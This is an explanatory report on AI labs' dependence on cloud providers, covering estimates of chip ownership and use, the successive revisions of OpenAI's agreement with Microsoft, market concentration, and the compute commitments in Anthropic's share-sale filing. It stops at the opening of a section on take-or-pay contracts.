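# AI labs' dependence on a few cloud providers, and what happens when data centres are late

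## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Large AI models need computing capacity, or compute, which consists of specialised chips and the powered buildings they run in. Developers use compute to train a model and then to run it for users, which is called inference. The developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very few of the chips they use. They rent chips from cloud providers, companies that own computers and sell access to them.

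Most of the world's AI chips belong to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. All except Meta run big cloud businesses. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, are younger, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest, with 850 megawatts of active capacity at the end of 2025.

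### From chip maker to lab

Several companies stand between a chip designer and a lab, and their obligations differ.

| Party | Owns | Owes | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia, for example) | The chips, until delivery | Working hardware | The purchase price |
| Site developer | Land, building, power equipment | A finished building with electricity; repayments to lenders | Rent |
| Cloud provider | Chips and servers | The price of the chips; rent on the building | Fees for compute |
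| Lab | Its models, and few or no chips | Fees for compute | Subscriptions and usage charges |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing resources behind AI, names Crusoe, a developer, and Blue Owl, an investment firm, as owners or co-owners of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Oracle reportedly buys all the compute there. OpenAI uses it and, as far as Epoch's researchers know, holds no stake in the campus.

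Payments along the supply chain fall due at different times. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. Oracle has told investors that it pays nothing on its data centre leases until it receives the completed buildings and their utilities. The cloud provider cannot sell computing power until the chips are running. If a building is late, the developer loses rent, the cloud provider loses fees, and whoever has already taken delivery of the chips has money tied up in idle hardware.

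Contracts can shift these losses from one party to another. Labs tend to sign multi-year contracts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis describes five-year terms as typical. A lab may make a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for capacity once the supplier delivers it, whether or not the lab uses it. This protects the supplier if demand falls, but it does not remove counterparty risk, the risk that the other side fails to deliver or to pay.

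A lender who doubts that a young tenant will keep paying can ask for a backstop, a promise by a third company to cover part of the loss if the tenant or borrower stops paying. Nvidia backstops loans for some of its customers. These loans totalled $3.5 billion at the last count, according to a July 2026 Financial Times column excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The borrower is often a special purpose vehicle, a company created to hold the assets, contracts and debt of a single transaction.

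Energisation is when a site receives the electrical power it needs to run. Until then, even a finished building full of chips earns no revenue. Force majeure is a contract clause that excuses a party from its duties when events outside its control prevent it from performing them. A developer running late because it is waiting for a grid connection would benefit from a broad reading of that clause.

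### Gigawatts, H100-equivalents and dollars

Companies announce data centres in gigawatts, buy chips by the unit and sign contracts in dollars. To compare these, researchers convert AI chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure (1,979 trillion), then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

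The conversion is based on chips' theoretical speed, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where calculation is usually the bottleneck. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that newer hardware can improve inference by much more than its raw speed would suggest.

Critical IT load is the useful figure for estimating a data centre's compute. It is the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Companies do not always say whether their gigawatts mean this or the power of the whole site, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but its critical IT load is about 1,450 watts when its share of the server, the network and other computing equipment is included.

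The amount of compute in a gigawatt of critical IT load depends on the chip. The per-chip values below come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
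| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

A gigawatt of GB200s provides about three-quarters more compute than a gigawatt of H100s, so a lab that triples its power capacity while moving to newer chips more than triples its compute.

Dollars are the least stable of the three measures, so a contract's dollar value is a poor guide to the compute it covers unless the date and price are also known. GB200 racks, with networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per chip, which puts the computing equipment for one gigawatt at just under $24 billion, excluding the building. Renting the same gigawatt would have cost nearly $14 billion a year at the $3.30 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis found in its August 2025 survey of long contracts. Prices then rose, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. If those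 chips are of the same generation as the GB200, as Epoch AI presumes, that is more than three times the 2025 rate.

### Who owns the chips

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have published estimates of the split. After checking these against the companies' capital spending, Epoch AI settled on rough shares of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue: 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% for Oracle.

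Large buyers also get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10%, this raises the estimate of how many chips they bought by 3 to 6%. The model then draws the uncertain inputs at random many times to produce a median and a 90% range.

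CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and revenue, which allows a partial check. The researchers' estimate of its fleet implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, and the actual figure was $5.1 billion. This is good evidence for the conversion from power to chips, but not for the division of Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers, which relies mostly on analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of world AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. An earlier version of the analysis had the share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the figures are too imprecise to support conclusions that depend on a few percentage points. Google is the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly TPUs, or roughly a quarter of the world total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese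 companies together hold just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. A separate estimate for 2024 and 2025 puts the smuggled chips at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI treats the technology company that controls compute as its owner, even if outside investors co-own the data centre through a joint venture or special purpose vehicle, or the chips are collateral for a loan. This definition is useful for identifying who can decide what the chips do, but it is a poor guide to who loses money when a tenant stops paying.

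### Chips sold and chips running

These ownership figures mostly count chips that vendors have sold, some of which may still be in warehouses. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes one quarter, only those sold by the end of September, about 16 million, were running at that date. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. On these assumptions, roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the AI compute ever sold was not yet running.

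A three-month delay creates such a wide gap mainly because global AI computing capacity is growing so fast. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

There is little direct evidence on how long chips wait before they start running. In May 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. But in early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 waited months after the servers arrived because the racks overheated. A single average also hides the variation between chips. If two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once, while the total sold triples to 20 million over that year, about 11 million would be running. Assuming a one-year delay for every chip would give only 6.7 million.

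Buyers have a strong incentive to install chips soon after buying them. Each chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so a company of CoreWeave's size that bought a full quarter's chips in advance would have billions of dollars' worth in storage. Epoch AI also argues that lasting installation problems would eventually reduce chip sales, so strong sales suggest there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. They don't rule out a current one, because customers may keep buying chips to secure their place in the queue even when late data centres prevent them from installing those chips.

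### Who uses the compute

AI chip use is distributed differently from ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs had for research, training and inference in December 2025, counting both compute they rented and compute they received from a parent company.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
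| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The rows vary in reliability. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the researchers converted it into a chip count using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives a similar result of 1.64 million. Anthropic's row starts from a figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, so the source isn't neutral. Reported spending suggests a lower figure, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo puts its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain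 the difference. SpaceXAI's row comes mostly from company statements about two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. The accompanying documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

For labs inside hyperscalers, the difficulty is estimating how the parent company divides its chips. Google owned an estimated 4.98 million H100-equivalents. In the model, 69% of them are running and DeepMind uses 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million. The 69% comes from the installation delay. The 46% combines a statement by Google's finance chief, that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, with a good deal of guesswork about DeepMind's share of each half. Meta also needs chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and it doesn't publish how many go to its lab.

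Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own cloud platforms, and the compute this uses could be counted as either the lab's or the cloud provider's. The estimates follow the labs' accounts, so they include it for Anthropic, which pays for the chips, and exclude it for OpenAI, which did not pay for them. This choice can change a lab's figure by 10 to 25%.

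The medians for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the compute in operation if 16 million were running. If a longer delay meant that only 12 million were running, Google and Meta would also have had smaller fleets to share out, and the five labs' total would fall to about 5.6 million, or 47%. Both estimates support Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, although the second is only slightly below half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, image generation and biology.

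OpenAI and Anthropic's share of world compute was already rising in 2025, when they grew faster than the industry. In a simple illustration from the same article, two labs that together start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the total reach about 80% within five years. Long before then, they would be competing for capacity that other customers hold under long contracts.

### How concentrated is ownership?

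Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. The index is 10,000 if one company owns everything and 100 if a hundred companies own equal shares. The shares used here are Epoch AI's estimates for individual companies divided by a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Several of those estimates are as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

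| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 | 71.5% | 1,244 |

Among the remaining owners, CoreWeave and SpaceX together add only about 26 points to the index. If we count all Chinese companies as one owner and assume that none of the others is bigger than CoreWeave, the rest add at most another 100 or so. That puts the index between roughly 1,270 and 1,370, about what eight equal owners would produce. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by that standard the ownership of AI chips is only moderately concentrated.

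A concentration index based on chip ownership understates how limited a lab's options are, because Meta did not rent out its chips in 2025 and Google kept about half of its compute for itself. A lab's dependence also varies with how many suppliers it uses. At the end of 2025, Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a single supplier scores 10,000, a customer with two suppliers scores at least 5,000. OpenAI's minimum was about 3,300, based on its three principal suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

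There is even less choice among chip designers than among cloud providers. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of total compute, which alone adds at least 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for chip supply. Two seemingly independent cloud providers may be waiting for chips from the same designer, and a fault like the overheating racks of early 2025 would affect both.

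A worldwide index treats chips in China and Texas as substitutes, even though US export controls keep Chinese buyers from getting many of the leading chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A lab that must keep its work in one country, or near one grid, has fewer options than the table suggests.

The index is also a year old. In early December 2026, Epoch AI's published shares still stopped at the fourth quarter of 2025, because the count for the following quarter was not final when the researchers did the analysis. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power vendors sell each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Buyers took roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that growth rate they would take about 33 million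 in 2026, and the chips behind the 71% figure would make up less than two-fifths of the stock by the end of the year.

Some of the new chips are going to new kinds of owner. Anthropic has ordered TPUs to own outright. SpaceX, whose fleet had reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, now rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity as the property of their cloud partners, but Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that the labs "are becoming hyperscalers", which may prove right in time.

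## OpenAI and Microsoft: from one supplier to several

Until 2025, OpenAI got nearly all its compute from or through Microsoft. By early 2026 it had agreements with at least six cloud providers. OpenAI and Microsoft also rewrote their agreement three times in fifteen months.

### From exclusive supplier to "primary" partner

The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, then a research group with little to sell. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two would build supercomputers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI also agreed to move its existing services to Azure and to license technology to Microsoft. Bass (2019) observed in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI* that the investment brought Microsoft a prominent cloud customer.

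Microsoft remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider even when OpenAI needed more computing capacity than Azure could supply. In June 2024 OpenAI began using Oracle's data centres, but through Microsoft, which extended Azure's AI platform onto Oracle's machines.

On 21 January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could buy capacity from another cloud provider, but only if Microsoft declined to supply it (Thurrott, *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI's Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity*). Microsoft added that it had "approved" OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. The same day, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank launched Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme, so OpenAI had needed Microsoft's consent for the largest project in its history.

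Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal on 28 October 2025. Under the new agreement, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft (2025) published no schedule for these purchases. Microsoft also backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their software, would stay exclusive to Azure until an independent panel confirmed a declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

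That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total, but the payments no longer depend on whether anyone has achieved AGI (Quartz, 2026).

| Date | New compute | Sale of OpenAI's models | Revenue sharing |
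|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft is preferred commercial partner | None announced |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal | API on Azure only | Both companies pay |
| October 2025 | OpenAI chooses, and buys $250 billion more from Azure | API on Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft is "primary" partner | Any cloud, but Azure first | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

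The April terms were the most recent as of late 2026, and 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still listed the $250 billion of purchases at the end of October. OpenAI's new products must launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" provide the features they need. Taken literally, the exception requires both conditions, so a technical shortcoming at Azure would not by itself free OpenAI to launch elsewhere first.

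### The other suppliers

OpenAI signed its first large contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and by September had expanded it to as much as $22.4 billion. In July it agreed with Oracle on 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the Oracle contract was worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. That summer OpenAI added Google to its public list of suppliers, but neither company disclosed an amount.

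Within a week of the October agreement, OpenAI signed a seven-year contract with Amazon worth $38 billion. In February 2026 the two companies expanded it by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Cerebras, which makes an unusually large AI chip and runs its own cloud, had agreed in January to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity, under a contract worth more than $10 billion according to press reports.

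| Supplier | Announced or reported value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | Mainly Nvidia |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Mainly Nvidia |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Nvidia, then Trainium |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Nvidia |
| Cerebras | Over $10 billion | Cerebras |
| Google | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

These sums cover different periods, and some are known only from press reports. They are also intended spending, mostly on capacity that did not exist when the companies signed.

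### How a lab becomes dependent on its supplier

An exclusivity clause is the most direct form of dependence, since the customer cannot buy elsewhere when its supplier runs out of capacity. A right of first refusal looks much milder but can still deter competitors, because a rival provider has to find a site, secure electricity and quote a price knowing that Microsoft may take the order.

Investors can also pay in cloud credit, which the lab can spend only with the investor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2019 that much of the first $1 billion would eventually return to Microsoft, according to Diagram's *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*. Semafor reported in 2023 that a significant part of Microsoft's later $10 billion investment was also in cloud computing. Credit costs the investor less than its face value. If $1 billion of computing at list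 prices costs $600 million to provide, the investor gets $1 billion of shares for $600 million, and the lab's engineers spend the next few years building on the investor's platform.

Software can tie a lab to a type of chip. Developers write the most demanding parts of a model's code for particular hardware, and for Nvidia's chips they mostly use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A lab can keep most of this code when it moves between clouds that use Nvidia chips, but to move to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs it has to rewrite and retune the code, then check that the model still trains properly. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Amazon, the only large cloud provider that offers the chip.

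Moving data out of a cloud is expensive for most customers, though probably not for a frontier lab. A typical list price for large transfers is five cents a gigabyte, so moving 100 petabytes would cost $5 million, while Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2025 cloud spending at $16.3 billion. Time is a bigger obstacle, since the same transfer takes about three months at 100 gigabits per second. The lab must also find a second cluster of the right size, which may not exist in a tight market, then connect it to its own systems and secure it.

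A lab that sells through its supplier's cloud may have trouble leaving because its customers are there. Before April 2026, a company that kept its data with Amazon had to go to Azure, or to OpenAI directly, to use the API. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that Amazon's cloud chief had described fast-growing customer interest in OpenAI's products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from its products hosted by Microsoft, and since April it has received none. OpenAI therefore has good reason to steer customers towards its own service or other clouds.

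### What Microsoft obtained by renegotiating

In 2025 Microsoft had a contractual veto over OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure, which let it demand concessions. OpenAI was also short of time, because a funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Microsoft agreed in October, two months before the deadline. In return it received its 27% stake, the $250 billion of purchases and a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that qualify as AGI.

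Microsoft announced the $250 billion and the end of the right of first refusal in the same sentence, but it did not describe one as payment for the other. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Change Partnership Yet Again* presents the money as the price of ending the right, but the companies were settling so many terms at once that it is hard to put a price on any single right.

OpenAI was in a stronger position by April 2026. Its February agreement with Amazon made Amazon the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action because it believed the arrangement would breach Azure's exclusivity. Six weeks later Microsoft gave up that exclusivity. In return, it no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and a dispute about AGI could no longer cut short its own income from OpenAI. The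 Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news. The fall suggests investors thought Microsoft had given up more than it gained, though one day's price movement is weak evidence.

The $250 billion commitment remained in place after both changes. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend $250 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion for the quarter to September 2026 alone, a rate that would shorten the time to just over six years. A long purchase commitment can keep a customer almost as effectively as exclusivity, because OpenAI cannot spend money promised to Azure on a cheaper rival.

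### Supplier, investor, distributor and competitor

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, about 25% in mid-2026, reduces the conflict between them over prices but doesn't remove it. If Microsoft raises OpenAI's bill by $1, it collects the whole dollar as a supplier and loses about 25 cents as a shareholder, leaving it 75 cents better off before tax.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through Azure and builds them into Copilot, its AI assistant. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with others, and by June 2026 it was developing its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). It has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, which buys Azure capacity.

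These roles conflict most when chips are scarce. Microsoft can give a new cluster to OpenAI, Copilot, other Azure customers or its own researchers. Its annual report warns investors that many of its AI partners compete with it, and that it "may modify capacity allocations, deployment priorities, pricing" during shortages. The warning confirms that Microsoft sees allocation as something it can change, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft has held capacity back from OpenAI, because companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

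Microsoft has a strong financial reason to treat OpenAI well. OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026. "'Around 70%' of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI" (Corden, 2026) estimates that it also supplied around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. By June the backlog was $678 billion, with an average duration of about 2.3 years. Microsoft's finance leases, many of them for data centres, had 13 years left on average, and it had signed another $329 billion of leases that had not yet begun. If OpenAI left when its contracts ended, Microsoft would still owe rent on the buildings.

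OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026. That equals about three months of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI at the year's average rate, or less at the final quarter's faster rate. Microsoft's customers usually have 30 to 60 days to pay.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to collect documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published by FTC staff in January 2025, found that the cloud companies had acquired shares or rights to revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

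FTC staff thought such terms could make it costlier for labs to change suppliers and harder for other developers to obtain compute and skilled engineers. They also noted that a cloud partner may see technical and business information that its competitors cannot. This was a study, not a legal case, and staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Their account of how the contracts work is strong evidence because it draws on internal documents. Their concerns about competition are predictions, and Microsoft has since given up some of the rights that prompted them.

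The European Commission concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply to their partnership. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said officials would keep examining the partnership's exclusivity terms.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar decision in March 2025, after almost fifteen months. It found that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of its commercial policy, which would have allowed a merger investigation. A central piece of evidence was that OpenAI relied less on Microsoft for compute after the January 2025 amendment, which the companies made during the CMA's review. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the decision did not give the partnership a clean bill of health.

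Both authorities have since turned to the cloud market as a whole. A CMA inquiry found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of British cloud customers switch provider each year, and recommended a further investigation that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025 the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the stricter duties of its Digital Markets Act, aiming to finish within about a year. Rules on transfer fees and compatibility would help ordinary businesses more than OpenAI, whose main difficulty is finding enough chips.

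### The case for supplier money

Without a rich supplier, OpenAI might not have become a frontier lab. SiliconANGLE (2019) wrote that Microsoft's investment would help it keep up with Google and Facebook, which could pay for research out of their own profits. Few other investors would then have put $1 billion into a research group with hardly any revenue, and none of them could also have designed and run its supercomputers. On this view, Microsoft got exclusivity in return for taking a risk that nobody else wanted.

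The argument is weaker for the years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when many investors wanted a share of OpenAI. Still, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Much of that growth came while Microsoft had exclusivity or a right of first refusal, so these rights did not stop OpenAI from expanding quickly. They may have slowed it, since OpenAI sought other suppliers as soon as it could.

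Suppliers now compete for OpenAI's business by offering it money or shares. Microsoft had put $11.9 billion into the company by June 2026, less than half of what it received from OpenAI in the preceding twelve months. Amazon offered up to $50 billion and won a much larger cloud contract. The chip designer AMD granted OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if OpenAI buys enough of its chips and AMD's share price rises far enough. Suppliers would not offer such terms to a captive customer, but each offer comes with a large purchase commitment, so OpenAI loses some of its bargaining power once it signs.

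### How far the new contracts reduce the risk

On paper, OpenAI has spread its purchases widely. The five contracts with known values total about $720 billion, of which Oracle has 42%, Microsoft 35% and Amazon 19%. These shares give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 3,300, the same as three equal suppliers would.

The new contracts ended Microsoft's veto over where OpenAI buys and sells, but actual spending has been slower to shift to other suppliers. OpenAI's cloud spending rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. At that growth rate, it would have spent about $25 billion between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft's $24.1 billion for the same twelve months includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments. If those made up a fifth of it, Azure still received about $19 billion, or roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's cloud spending, which alone puts the index above 5,600.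 If OpenAI's spending grew faster, Microsoft's share would be lower, but total spending would have to reach about $39 billion for that share to fall to half.

Some of the suppliers also depend on each other. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so capacity that OpenAI rents from Microsoft can be in the same buildings as capacity it rents from CoreWeave. Oracle relies on outside developers for its OpenAI campuses, several of which are late.

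Most of the chips OpenAI uses come from Nvidia, whichever company owns the data centre. In its annual filing, Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI considers it very likely to be the company. Trainium, AMD and Cerebras chips will reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia only as they come into service and OpenAI adapts its software to them.

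Suppliers are much more likely to all be late together when their delays share a cause. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 20% chance of delivering late. If their delays are independent, all three will be late less than 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of that 20% comes from one common cause, such as a faulty generation of chips, that delays all three. Each supplier is still late 20% of the time, but the chance that all three are late rises to about 10%.

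Lenders can also cause delays at several suppliers at once, and OpenAI can do little about this by adding more suppliers. The lenders financing Oracle's campuses and CoreWeave's chips are relying largely on OpenAI to pay its bills. If they came to doubt that it could, borrowing would become more expensive for several of its suppliers at the same time, and construction could slow at otherwise unrelated sites.

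## Anthropic's compute contracts: fixed payments, uncertain delivery

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to tell investors what it owed its suppliers. It disclosed the minimum payments, notice periods and conditions in its contracts. The same terms remain private for most of OpenAI's contracts.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before a public share sale, appeared on 26 October with the total of Anthropic's obligations left blank. Anthropic filled in the total and added third-quarter results on 2 November, then raised the total slightly on 10 November. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) increased the sale to 980 million shares and set the price at $83.

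### Reconciling the totals

In October, journalists had to add up the contracts themselves, and they counted different things. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud contracts, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

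By the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

On 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion. The extra $5.5 billion probably comes from new or amended contracts, since Anthropic was still negotiating with suppliers that autumn. Its commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

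EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule from the 10 November amendment. The amounts for the two later periods and the yearly averages are calculated from that schedule.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
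| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

Half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. The average drops after that because few contracts run that long. Anthropic will presumably sign more if it keeps growing.

The table of obligations omits Anthropic's agreement to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, because the price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. The order is estimated at $125 billion to $150 billion. If the $900.9 billion figure also excludes it, Anthropic's plans total more than $1 trillion.

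An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, could not establish whether that figure covers the same agreements as the smaller minimum in the filing, so the minimum is not necessarily a correction.

Anthropic can easily pay the first year's bill. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. It raised $79.4 billion before fees by selling shares in November. (The analyst Nick Patience gives $81.3 billion, which matches the whole offering, including shares that existing owners sold.) Together these come to about $226 billion, more than three times what is due by September 2027, though the larger payments come after that.

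### How take-or-pay works in practice

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the amounts after the 2 November amendment.

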